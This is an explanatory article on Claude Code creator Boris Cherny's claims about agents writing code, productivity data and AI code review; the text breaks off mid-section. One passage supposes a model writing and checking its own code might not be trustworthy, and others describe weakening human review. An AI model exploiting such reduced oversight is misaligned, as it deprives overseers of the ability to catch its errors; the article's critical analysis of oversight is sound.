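# Boris Cherny on how AI agents will change software engineering

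## Product overhang, latent demand and fast prototyping

Boris Cherny created Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He heads the team that builds the tool. In interviews and talks, most of them from 2026, Cherny argues that engineers will stop writing code and will direct AI systems that write it, and that the job will merge with product and design work. He works for the company that sells the tool, and many of the figures behind his forecasts are his own estimates. The forecasts grew out of a few ideas about how to build products on language models, which he formed while making Claude Code.

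Cherny studied economics, dropped out of college to run a startup at 18 and later worked at a hedge fund, according to Platformer's May 2026 interview *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He then spent about seven years at Meta. By the end he led code quality at the company across Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, as he recounts in The Pragmatic Engineer's March 2026 podcast episode *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny*. In September 2024 he joined Anthropic, on a small team called Labs whose task was to find ways to turn models' abilities into products.

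Cherny often uses the terms "agent" and "pull request". An agent is a language model that can carry out a task over many steps by using tools, such as ones that read files or run programs. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase, which someone normally reviews before it is added.

### The first prototype

Before Claude Code existed, Cherny wrote his first pull request at Anthropic by hand, and a colleague rejected it and told him to use an internal tool called Clyde. Clyde took about 40 seconds to start, and Cherny needed half a day to work out its options, but it then produced a working pull request on the first attempt. This was his first surprise at Anthropic, because the AI tools he had known until then completed a line of code at a time.

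Soon afterwards he wanted to learn Anthropic's API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. He wrote a small chat program that ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, so that he would not have to design a graphical interface. Then he gave the model one tool, the ability to run terminal commands, by adapting an example from Anthropic's documentation. In a February 2026 episode of Y Combinator's podcast *The Light Cone* (transcript from Versolexis), Cherny described asking the model, Sonnet 3.5, what music he was listening to. It wrote a short program in AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac applications, and used it to query the music player. Cherny did not know AppleScript and would not have thought to answer the question with code.

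Cherny posted the result on Slack and got two reactions. Two days after writing the prototype, he gave it to his team, and the next morning the engineer who sat across from him was using it to write code. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that use inside the company rose so steeply that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use the tool. Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025.

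### Product overhang

Cherny calls what he had stumbled on "product overhang", the gap between what a model can already do and what existing products let it do. Sonnet 3.5 could write and run a program to answer a question about the world outside the chat window. But Cherny told Platformer that the coding products of the time were editors and editor extensions that offered "fancy autocomplete".

That picture of the competition is a little too simple, because other people had seen the gap too. The introduction to Latent Space's *Claude Code*, an interview from spring 2025, credits Aider, another terminal tool, with an earlier success. It also lists agents such as Devin that took a task and returned a whole pull request, with mixed results.

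The idea can be tested by holding the model fixed, changing the product around it, and seeing whether people can do more. The music question is a small example of this, since the only change was that the model got a tool. Early uptake at Anthropic also supports the idea, although staff used the product for free while outside users were spending about $6 a day.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run something closer to a controlled comparison. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Opus 4.5's performance on the same tasks in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. When METR resampled the results to test the difference, Claude Code came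 out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about as often as not. A fourfold increase in the amount of text the model could process barely changed the estimate. GPT-5 likewise did no better in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than in a general-purpose METR setup.

ReAct already gives the model tools and lets it run, so METR was comparing one agent with another and did not test the jump from autocomplete to agent. Still, the result suggests that most of the gain came with the move to a simple agent, and that the later refinements of Claude Code added little to what the model can do alone. They may matter more when a person watches the work and steps in, which nobody did in METR's tasks.

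The main evidence against overhang as an explanation of Claude Code's success comes from Cherny himself. On *The Light Cone* he said that when the tool was released in February 2025, it wrote perhaps 10% of his own code, because it was not very good at coding yet. Adoption outside Anthropic was slow. Cherny dates the first big jump to May 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Huxiu's *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026), a Chinese summary of a later podcast, reports that growth accelerated again with successive Opus models. Use took off when a better model arrived in a broadly similar product, whereas overhang would predict growth when a new product made better use of an existing model.

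It is not a clean experiment either, because Claude Code became generally available in the same month, May 2025. Orosz (2025), in *How Claude Code is built*, reports that usage rose more than tenfold over the next three months. The 10% figure is also uncertain. In the Latent Space interview, recorded before the May models came out, Cherny said that Claude Code had written 80% or more of its own code. The two numbers may measure different things, one engineer's output and one small codebase, or Cherny may have understated the first when he recalled it a year later. If the higher number is closer to the truth, the models of early 2025 could already do much of the work, and overhang deserves more of the credit.

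Product overhang seems to explain well why a quick prototype was useful on a 2024 model, but better models are a more likely explanation for most of the growth since. The model's unused ability in 2024 was tool use. Cherny says that for coding itself, the product was ahead of what the model could do.

### Latent demand

Cherny uses "latent demand" to mean an unserved want that users already show in their behavior, often by using a product for something it was not made for. Overhang is a model's unused ability. Either can exist without the other, since a model may be able to do things nobody needs, and people may want things no model can yet do.

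Cherny had run into the problem years earlier, at a startup that made decision software for doctors. Hardly anyone used it. He followed doctors around a San Francisco hospital for a couple of days and found that they had about five minutes between patients, which they spent walking to an old computer, starting it and signing in. A phone version also failed, because doctors accompanied by residents did not want to be seen looking at a phone. His later examples come from Facebook. According to *Latent Demand*, a summary of his February 2026 appearance on Lenny's Podcast, 40% of posts in Facebook Groups were people buying and selling before the company built Marketplace.

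Early Claude Code users wrote themselves notes in text files and had the model read them. The team turned this habit into CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it works in a codebase. Other users kept asking the model to think a task through without writing any code. Cherny noticed these requests on a Sunday night, wrote "plan mode" in about 30 minutes and shipped it by Monday morning. He says it only adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to code yet.

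In the third and largest case, Cherny saw a data scientist at Anthropic using Claude Code in a terminal to run database queries in mid-2025. A week later, the whole row of data scientists was using it. Outside the company, one person used it to monitor tomato plants and another to recover wedding photos from a corrupted hard drive. These people were putting up with a programmer's interface for tasks that had little to do with programming. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which puts the same agent into a desktop app for people who do not code.

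Cherny also applies the idea of latent demand to the model. Developers watch what the model tends to do when it has tools and a goal, then design the product to make that easier. He contrasts this with the usual practice of treating a model as a component that performs one step in a larger program. For example, an early version of Claude Code's search function indexed the user's code in a database, but the index went stale whenever the code changed and raised questions about who could read it. The team tried several alternatives, and letting the model search files with ordinary commands worked best. Saying that a model "wants" something is imprecise, but the practical advice is to try the model with few constraints before deciding where to add them.

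Latent demand in its ordinary sense does not explain the first terminal prototype. Nobody had asked for a coding agent in a terminal, and the Slack post drew almost no interest. Cherny concedes this when he says that latent demand shaped everything in the product after the initial version. The second sense fits better, since the model gave the AppleScript answer unprompted and it turned out to be useful. But Cherny saw what the answer meant only after he had built the prototype.

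A more general objection is that such signals are easy to pick out in hindsight. The tomato plants are well known because Cowork followed. Cherny doesn't count the odd uses that led nowhere, so it is hard to say how reliable these signals are. He can also draw different lessons from the same feature. In spring 2025 he told Latent Space that CLAUDE.md was a case of "do the simple thing first", after the team had toyed with elaborate memory systems. By 2026 he was presenting it as a case of latent demand. The two accounts are compatible, but CLAUDE.md is weak evidence for either principle because it can be used to illustrate both.

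The team now has a rule for releasing features that is fixed in advance, which is better evidence. Simon Willison, a programmer who published a conversation about Claude Code in July 2026, reports that new features go to Anthropic's employees first and that the team releases only those that keep people using them. Employees are an imperfect stand-in for customers, though. When Cherny replaced the running list of files Claude Code had read with a one-line count, staff tried it for a month and he fixed a dozen or so complaints, but some outside users still wanted the details back.

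### Building for the next model

Cherny advises founders to build for the model of six months from now. This assumes that models will keep improving, that founders can guess roughly how, and that a product built for today's model will lose to a rival built for the next one. For agents, the guess is that they will use tools better and work longer unattended. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* (2026), another summary of the Lenny's Podcast episode, reports his figures for unattended work as 15 to 30 seconds at a stretch with Sonnet 3.5 and 10 to 30 minutes with Opus 4.6.

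In spring 2025, before Claude Code's success, Cherny told Latent Space that a team wanting broad appeal immediately would build an editor like Cursor. He said Anthropic had deliberately chosen a barer product that might be big a year later, as the model improved, and it was. But he also wrongly guessed, early in 2025, that the terminal would remain the main way to use Claude Code for only three more months. People were still using it there a year later.

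The advice is easier to follow inside Anthropic than outside. Cherny's team tries new models before release, and a large company can fund a product that does not work well yet. A founder with less money has to keep the company running for the six months and guess at improvements that Anthropic's staff can anticipate.

The same reasoning makes Cherny suspicious of scaffolding, the code and instructions that developers build around a model to compensate for its weaknesses. He estimates that scaffolding can improve performance by 10 to 20% in some domains, but that the next model usually eliminates the gain. So he tells developers to treat it as technical debt, work that gets a result now but has to be redone or removed later. A framed copy of "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, hangs where the team sits. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing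 computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge.

At Y Combinator's Startup School in late July 2026, Cherny said that for the new model Opus 5, his team at Anthropic had deleted more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions sent to the model at the start of every session. In Huxiu's Chinese translation of the talk, *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026), he also urges users to delete their custom instructions every six months and restore an instruction only if the model repeatedly makes mistakes without it.

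The 10 to 20% is Cherny's rule of thumb, and the right amount of scaffolding seems to depend on the model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in the bare loop, while GPT-5 did better in a more elaborate setup where several copies of the model propose and rate each action. Cherny's argument for treating scaffolding as debt also does not cover everything in a product. He says the code that remains around the model in Claude Code is nearly all user interface, permissions and safety checks, and a smarter model does not obviously remove the need for a permission system.

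Cherny's argument is also in some tension with his own practice. He says no part of Claude Code's code is more than six months old. If code is that easy to rewrite, temporary scaffolding is easy to build and replace too, and a 15% gain for half a year might well be worth having. The stronger reason to remove scaffolding is that old instructions can hold a newer model back.

### Twenty versions in an afternoon

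The team designs things differently now that writing code takes less effort. On *The Light Cone*, Cherny said he can now write 20 prototypes of an idea and ship the best within a couple of hours, whereas designers using mock-up tools such as Origami or Framer would once have made three in two weeks. The spinner, the small animation that shows Claude Code is busy, went through about 100 versions, about 80 of which he threw away. For the to-do list, he made 15 or 20 working prototypes in a day and a half.

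Cherny's explanation is that a bad idea wastes less work when software is easier to build. When building took a lot of work, a team could make few attempts, so it had to plan carefully with specifications and meetings. With easier building, it can try things and see how they feel. This suits Cherny, who reckons that at least half his ideas are bad and that he cannot tell which half beforehand. His team mostly skips written product requirements and passes working versions around.

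The effort then shifts from specifying features to choosing between versions, which has not sped up nearly as much. The condensed file display took about 30 prototypes, a month of use by staff, and then further rounds with annoyed users. A feature that lets several agents work as a team took months and, by Cherny's guess, hundreds of versions before it felt right.

Cowork is his favourite example of speed. The team built it in about ten days, largely with Claude Code, as Cherny also told Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*. Before that, the team had spent a couple of months trying out ideas for such a product, and it could reuse the existing desktop app and the agent inside it. Much of the new work went into safety, including a virtual machine that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. Anthropic added a protection against deletion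 only after a user accidentally lost files.

### Whether an overhang remains

Cherny thinks models can still do a great deal that products don't let them do. He told Platformer in May 2026 that it was "still the same feeling today" as in 2024, and at Startup School in July he advised founders to look for businesses in this gap. *Boris Cherny at the Computer History Museum* (Ko, 2026) reports that he called the gap "model overhang" at the museum in September and returned to the example of a model that could write a whole file while its interface offered to finish the next line.

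Cowork is probably the best support for the claim. It gave an existing agent a friendlier interface, and Cherny says its use grew much faster than Claude Code's had at first, although it also had a famous name and a far stronger model. Another of his examples is evidence against the claim, because the product stayed the same and the improvement came from a new model. Earlier attempts in Cowork had gone only "okay", but with the new model it booked eight flights and five hotels for him with one mistake, a room at about $5,000 a night.

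Claude Code has a setting that removes all of its built-in instructions, and Anthropic's team uses it to test whether the instructions still help. Cherny said in July that Opus 5 was slightly smarter without them. He keeps some anyway because they make the product behave as users expect.

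## From writing code to directing agents

Cherny's best-known claim is that coding is solved, but he told Platformer in May 2026 that this is true "for the kinds of coding that I do". He works on small, simple codebases, such as Claude Code's fairly new terminal program and its desktop and mobile apps. He said coding is not yet solved for customers with very large and complicated codebases, such as NASA, because the model still makes mistakes.

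He also distinguishes coding from engineering. He estimates that typing code once took about half his day, and the rest went to talking to users, coming up with ideas, debugging and planning. So an engineer whose agents write all the code still has about half the old job to do.

Reports from customers fit the narrow version of the claim. About 36% of pull requests at the payments company Stripe now start as a prompt to Claude Code, according to Anthropic's promotional interview series *Office Hours with Boris Cherny*. The share seems to be much higher at young startups. In May, Cherny asked a couple of hundred people from the latest Y Combinator batch whether Claude Code wrote all their code, and half raised their hands. Only one person said it wrote none. A show of hands in front of the tool's creator is a rough measure, and some of Stripe's other pull requests may also contain AI-written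 code. Still, the direction of the difference is consistent with Cherny's qualification.

### From one terminal to thousands of agents

In spring 2025, people usually worked with one agent in one terminal window. They chose the task, read the result and took over if it was poor. Cherny told Latent Space that he still made some changes by hand, such as intricate ones to a data model, because he had strong opinions about them and explaining them to Claude took longer than making them himself. But users were already giving up some control. They asked for a mode that let the agent edit files and run tests without stopping for permission, and the team added one.

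By early 2026 Cherny was running five agents in parallel. Each had its own copy of the codebase so they did not overwrite each other's work. He agreed on a plan with each agent before it wrote any code. In March he told The Pragmatic Engineer that he had been producing 10 or 20 pull requests a day without editing any code by hand. At this stage he decided what to build, whether the plan was sound and whether the result was good enough.

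Agents then took over much of the prompting. A main agent divides a job into parts and gives them to subagents, which are other copies of Claude. Cherny said at a Fortune conference in June that another Claude does the prompting in most Claude Code sessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code by hand’*). His main example was Bun, a program for running JavaScript. The engineer Jarred Sumner used agents to translate it from one programming language to another in six days. Cherny said the job would have taken a human team about a year.

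Lichtenberg warns against reading much into the Bun example, because Sumner created Bun and knows it better than anyone. The job also had an unusually clear goal, since the new version was supposed to behave like the old one. In projects like this, the person defines the whole job and judges the finished product, while agents decide how to divide up the work.

A loop is an automated routine that prompts agents repeatedly, so a person does not have to start each job. Anthropic uses loops to keep improving its codebase, and Claude also looks through GitHub, Slack and X for things to build. Cherny says he often wakes up to find pull requests that Claude thought of, wrote and tested overnight, with screenshots attached. The person sets up the loop and then chooses among the proposals.

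At the same conference, Cherny said he had managed a few hundred agents that morning and that on some days he managed thousands or tens of thousands (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code …*). The count depends partly on how finely the software divides a job, so it is a poor measure of how much work gets done. But one person can inspect little of what so many agents do, since someone with 10,000 agents and an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each. That person can still set goals, limits and automatic checks, and look closely at a few results.

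### Writing a team's knowledge into the codebase

In July 2026 Cherny argued that a team should write what it knows into rules, tests and instruction files, so that an agent can work in the codebase without extra context. A new colleague learns a team's habits by talking to people, but an agent starts a session with only the code, its instructions and whatever it can look up. If the team's conventions exist only in people's heads, someone has to explain them in every prompt, which becomes impossible once agents do the prompting.

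Different kinds of knowledge belong in different places. If reviewers keep objecting to the same pattern, the team can write a lint rule, which automatically flags every occurrence. A test can record how the program should behave. Conventions that are hard to check automatically can go into CLAUDE.md, though an agent may overlook or misread them.

This advice is compatible with Cherny's other advice to delete custom instructions every six months if developers mainly delete instructions on how to do the work, which a better model may not need. They still need to keep a record of facts that even a very capable model can't infer, such as a company's promise to support an old file format.

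Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that code quality at Meta accounted for a double-digit percentage of engineers' productivity. He gave the example of a team that stops halfway through moving to a new framework, leaving old and new methods side by side. An engineer or a model may then copy the wrong one. Finishing the move gives the agent a clear example to follow, and nobody has to write an instruction.

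The approach has a social drawback. At Anthropic, new employees ask Claude how to contribute code, when the next holiday is and how to file an expense receipt. Some new engineers told Cherny that they were getting to know their colleagues less as a result, so the team now encourages them to pair-program with another person. Written rules also tend to leave out the reasons behind a decision, and a mistaken rule does more damage when thousands of agents follow it.

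### How much of the code Claude writes

Cherny and Anthropic have given several percentages for code written by Claude, and they cover different bodies of code.

AI writes 100% of Cherny's own code. He told Platformer in May 2026 that he had not written a line in more than six months, and in June he said it had been about eight months.

In spring 2025, Cherny estimated that AI had written 80 to 90% of Claude Code's own codebase, with a lot of human review. In May 2026, he said the share had been 100% for more than six months, and that the same was true of Cowork and many other products.

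The figure for the whole company is lower. Cherny put it at about 80% on average in March 2026. Live in the Future's *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code* cites company data in which AI's share of merged code is above 80%. Press accounts sometimes conflate these figures. Goldman, for instance, says Claude Code writes all of Anthropic's code, which is more than the company's own figure.

Code counts as Claude's whether a person gave it a detailed plan or a single sentence, so none of these percentages shows how much people contributed.

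### Output per engineer

Cherny reported in February 2026 that output per engineer at Anthropic had grown by 150%, and in May he put the growth at about 250%. Those figures would put output at 2.5 times and then about 3.5 times its earlier level.

By Cherny's rough estimate, typing code used to take half his day. If agents reduced that time to nothing, an engineer could do at most twice as much, so on this estimate faster typing alone cannot explain the growth he reports. Either agents also speed up the other half of the work, for example by debugging, or the growth is in something other than finished engineering work.

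Anthropic has also reported an eightfold increase in code per engineer, but accounts differ on the baseline. Goldman dates the increase from the beginning of 2026, Live in the Future compares it with two years earlier, and Lichtenberg gives a baseline of 2021 to 2025. Lichtenberg's is probably the most reliable, because he takes it from Anthropic's own post. He also quotes the company's warning that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure volume, not quality.

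More code can even be a bad sign. A good engineer may fix a problem by deleting 500 lines, while an agent might add 500 that duplicate existing code and that someone then has to maintain. Counting pull requests has a similar flaw, since a team can raise the number by splitting its work into smaller pieces. Salesforce says it scores "effective output" instead of lines, and its technology chief told Cherny that output had doubled within a month or two without bugs doubling. That is a customer's estimate in Anthropic's marketing, but it at least takes quality into account.

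### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed evidence comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which the company published in October. The researchers combined employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars and interviewers' score cards, and interviewed 17 employees.

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. The figure covers only sessions that employees started themselves and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. It adds together the running time of all subagents, so ten subagents running for an hour count as ten hours, whatever they achieve. The researchers assumed that employees worked 40 hours a week.

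Commits per engineer, the changes each engineer saves to a codebase, had risen to about five times their December 2025 level. To see how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who had not. They followed the same people over time, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given month, and found that output rose after engineers adopted agents.

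This is better evidence than a company-wide total because it removes lasting differences between engineers and the effects of the company's growth. But the engineers chose when to start, and Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that adoption was not random. Someone who adopts an agent at the beginning of a big coding project would have written more code that month anyway.

They also checked quality by comparing code from agents with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. The agents' code was no more likely to be deleted or reverted, which is evidence against the extra code being mostly junk. But the deletion test covered only 90 days, and design problems can take longer to appear. People may also have given agents the easier changes.

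### Attention as the bottleneck

Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, which is why Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. The share of sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents or monitoring them, rose from 10% to 22%. An automatic classifier produced the 22% figure from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Some press reports wrongly described it as a share of employees' working time.

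In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, highlights that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read everything their agents produce in a 168-hour week. Much of that output is intermediate work, so nobody needs to read it all, but engineers have to choose what to look at.

Hochstein sees this as a familiar effect of automation, which changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. He thinks the agents are poor teammates because they can't tell when an interruption is worthwhile. One engineer in the study compared them to children who announce an unopened juice box as urgently as a bleeding finger. Hochstein also points out that the paper doesn't address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't matter, the agents' 80% waiting time may be as harmless as a printer sitting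 idle for most of the day.

The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Some of that comes from the company's growth, but the increase was still 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. They may be spending more time deciding what to do, the part of the job that Cherny says remains.

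### Who Anthropic hires

Junior people's share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. But the company tripled in size within a year, and Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes researchers as saying that technical hiring was still increasing in absolute terms.

AI is a plausible cause, and the junior share in non-technical departments barely changed. In Anthropic's April survey of its managers, about one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to cut back on hiring. Most in both groups did not, which suggests that AI is only part of the explanation. Hiring managers now value judgment and autonomy more, and expertise in a particular field less. Hochstein infers that they trust agents with the well-defined tasks juniors used to do, but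 not yet with a senior engineer's decisions. He worries that if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study, shortly before the company's expected stock market listing. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from evidence that they transform work, and it has not released the underlying data. It does make some awkward admissions in the study, including that none of its measures for protecting staff directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

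### METR's trials of developer speed

METR's first independent test of whether AI speeds up programming found that it slowed developers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in codebases they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

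The trial used tools from early 2025, so its speed result is now mostly of historical interest. It also took place in large, mature codebases, the kind for which Cherny says coding is not yet solved. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured has more lasting importance, because many productivity claims, including some of Cherny's, rely on people's own estimates.

In a follow-up METR published in February 2026, developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they most wanted its help. Running several agents at once also makes it hard to measure how long any one task took.

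These results suggest an improvement since early 2025, but they cannot confirm or rule out the gains Cherny reports for 2026. Developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but not that it doubles or triples their output.

### Judgment and loss of skill

Some engineers object that Cherny's account leaves out what is hard about their work. In LeadDev's *Claude Code creator says developers will become builders. Do they agree?* (2026), the software engineer Drew DeVault says engineering involves planning carefully and understanding how a solution fits a system's constraints. He thinks a machine will botch the job and calls the tools' results garbage. Katie Wokasch, head of product engineering at name.com, is more favorable to AI. She expects engineers to write less code and make more decisions, and thinks experienced people will still choose what to release.

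Cherny largely agrees with Wokasch. When Platformer suggested to him that coding also takes judgment and taste, he called the critique "totally right" and pointed to his distinction between coding and engineering. He disagrees with DeVault mainly about the quality of the code. Anthropic's comparison of deletions and reverts supports Cherny on that point, at least for Anthropic's own codebase, but it can't show whether anyone still understands the system well enough to change it safely.

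Even so, Cherny is starting to hand some of the judgment to Claude, which now proposes features as well as building them. But Anthropic says Claude's judgment still has large gaps when it chooses goals, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic employee's quote shows AI work has turned into a blur*. A person can reject a bad proposal, but as more proposals arrive, the choice depends more on which ones that person reviews carefully.

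Cherny does not feel that his own abilities are wasting away. He says that programming has always been changing. His grandfather programmed with punch cards in the Soviet Union, and later programmers moved to assembly language and then to languages such as JavaScript and Python. He sees talking to agents as the next step. People who enjoy writing code can still do it, as does a colleague who writes C++ by hand at weekends.

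The history shows that programmers can safely forget some skills. Most stopped reading machine code because the programs that produce it became very reliable. But by Cherny's own account, agents still make mistakes in large codebases. Someone has to be able to find those mistakes, and people have usually learned to do that by writing code.

Some of his colleagues are less relaxed about it. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Some worried about losing deeper technical skills, and some reported less mentoring. Experienced engineers can draw for years on what they learned by writing code by hand, so the risk is probably greater for people who start their careers directing agents.

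## Code review when agents write the code

At Meta, Cherny was one of the most prolific code reviewers. When he objected to something in a colleague's pull request, such as a badly named parameter, he logged it in a spreadsheet. Once a problem had come up more than three or four times, he wrote a lint rule for it. He now skips the spreadsheet. When he sees a problem in a pull request that a lint rule could catch, he tags Claude and asks it to write the rule, he told The Pragmatic Engineer in March 2026.

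Reviewers look for bugs and keep the design of a codebase consistent. They also learn what their colleagues are building, and their approval helps settle who is responsible if a change goes wrong. An agent may be able to do some of these jobs but not others.

Checking consistency is the part of code review closest to Cherny's spreadsheet. Cherny told Latent Space that by spring 2025 his team was already using Claude as a looser kind of linter. For example, it checked that comments matched the code, which is hard to express as a fixed rule. But this works best for standards that someone has written down. It is much harder to write a rule about whether a design will make later changes more difficult. Anthropic's commercial review tool focuses on bugs by default, according to its documentation.

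Still, design may be less of a worry than it was. According to a company report excerpted on skybrian-links, many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by June 2026, though not all agreed. These are the opinions of the vendor's own employees, and they concern code that other engineers have to understand and build on.

### The process in March 2026

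Cherny described the review process to The Pragmatic Engineer in March. Claude first tests its own work by running the existing tests and writing new ones where they seem useful. When it has changed Claude Code, it also launches a copy of the program to see whether it still works. Cherny says nobody programmed Claude to do this last check, which became common with Opus 4.5.

Claude then reviews the pull request. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others check the findings for duplicates and false alarms. Cherny estimated that this first round catches about 80% of bugs. Claude fixes some and leaves others to a person when it is unsure what to do. Linters and type checkers also run, and unlike a model, they produce the same result every time. Finally, an engineer reviews the change and decides whether to approve it.

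Cherny kept that engineer because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which care about security and privacy. He would happily skip review on a personal project, and he skipped it for the first internal versions of Claude Code. For a product with business customers, he said, "at least for now, there has to be a human in the loop".

A year earlier, he had told Latent Space that another reason was model alignment and safety. As models improve, automated review may become good enough that people no longer need to approve changes to keep quality high. They might still need to approve them for safety, because a lower bug count doesn't show that a model is trustworthy when the same model writes and checks the code.

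Anthropic released a version of the reviewer to business customers a few days after the interview. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments before its engineers had the tool, and 54% did afterwards. The 16% figure supports Cherny's case, because it suggests that human review had often been a quick skim. In one example, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said they would have missed the problem.

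The tool found problems in 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms, although busy engineers may ignore a doubtful finding without marking it, and the figure doesn't measure how many bugs the tool missed. Reviews cost $15 to $25 each on average, so someone who opened 20 pull requests a day would spend $300 to $500 daily on reviews.

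### From every change to the risky ones

Cherny was already calling review the bottleneck in March, according to *Code Review & Test Time Compute* (2026), a summary of his posts. At Fortune's conference in June, he said Anthropic had dealt with it by having several Claude agents with different personas work together on each review. This used a lot of computing power but caught "pretty much every bug", and a person still approved the result, Lichtenberg reports.

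Other companies ran into the same problem. In *Code review bottlenecks*, John Wang (2026) recounts that the median wait for a first review at the software company Assembled rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted agents. The engineers felt much faster, but the company was merging only slightly more pull requests. A LinearB analysis of 8.1 million pull requests, cited in a DEV Community article, found that AI-generated ones waited 4.6 times as long for review.

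One way to cope is to accept fewer changes. The maintainers of Pi, an open-source project, automatically close pull requests from people they do not yet trust, according to the February 2026 essay *the final bottleneck*. Assembled instead built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes, and Anthropic took the same approach.

By July, some changes to Claude Code no longer needed a human reviewer, Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work with Cherny, said that designated "code owners" still reviewed by hand every change to the most critical parts, including the system prompt. Claude increasingly did the whole review for the outer layers of the product.

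Wu said this took the team more than six months. At first, people reviewed everything. The team stopped human review of particular files once Claude's review seemed to be catching every issue in them. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to a set of test cases for checking later versions of the reviewer.

The team's latest account is *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), which Anthropic published in October. It says Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, a little less than the 100% Cherny gave in May. A second agent reviews each change without seeing the first agent's conversation. Once the pull request is open, it goes through automated tests, a search for bugs and a separate security review. A classifier then estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Changes to some parts of the codebase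 always need a person's approval.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. This is a big change, because traditional review was meant to have someone other than the author look at the code.

Anthropic partly compensates for this by making mistakes easy to undo. After the trial among employees, the team releases new features to other users gradually and can switch them off quickly. This works well for a broken menu but helps less if a bug has already leaked a customer's data.

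Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that Anthropic released Claude Ship, a set of reviewing agents, in beta in November. On the Claude Code team, an agent also commonly handles the work that follows a review. When the author returns to the pull request, the agent may already have fixed a problem that a reviewer found, according to Osmani (2026) in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*.

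### How many bugs review catches

Cherny's estimate of how many bugs Claude's review catches rose between March and June. In the podcast published on March 4, he said about 80%. Later that month he posted that the review found "99%+ of the bugs", according to gu-log's *Claude Code Catches 99%+ of Bugs, Engineers Just Sanity-Check* (2026). In June his estimate was "pretty much every bug".

The reviewer may well have improved between those dates. But nobody can measure a 99% catch rate directly, because that requires knowing about the bugs everyone missed. Cherny's figures seem to be impressions of how often missed bugs turned up later.

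Anthropic has published one much lower figure. It looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that an automated Claude review would have caught roughly a third of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These bugs were unusually hard to catch because each had already got past whatever checks were in place at the time, so a reviewer that catches 80% of all bugs could still catch only a third of these.

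The bugs that cause incidents matter most to users, though. Catching a third of them is a real gain over the old process, but about two thirds would still have got through.

The October figures are more encouraging. Between June and September, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20%. Reverts also undercount faults, since the team sometimes fixes a bad change with another change. The September code had also had less time to go wrong than the June code.

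### Shared blind spots

Adding reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of bugs, and their misses are independent. Out of 1,000 bugs, one reviewer would miss 200, while three together would miss 8 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%).

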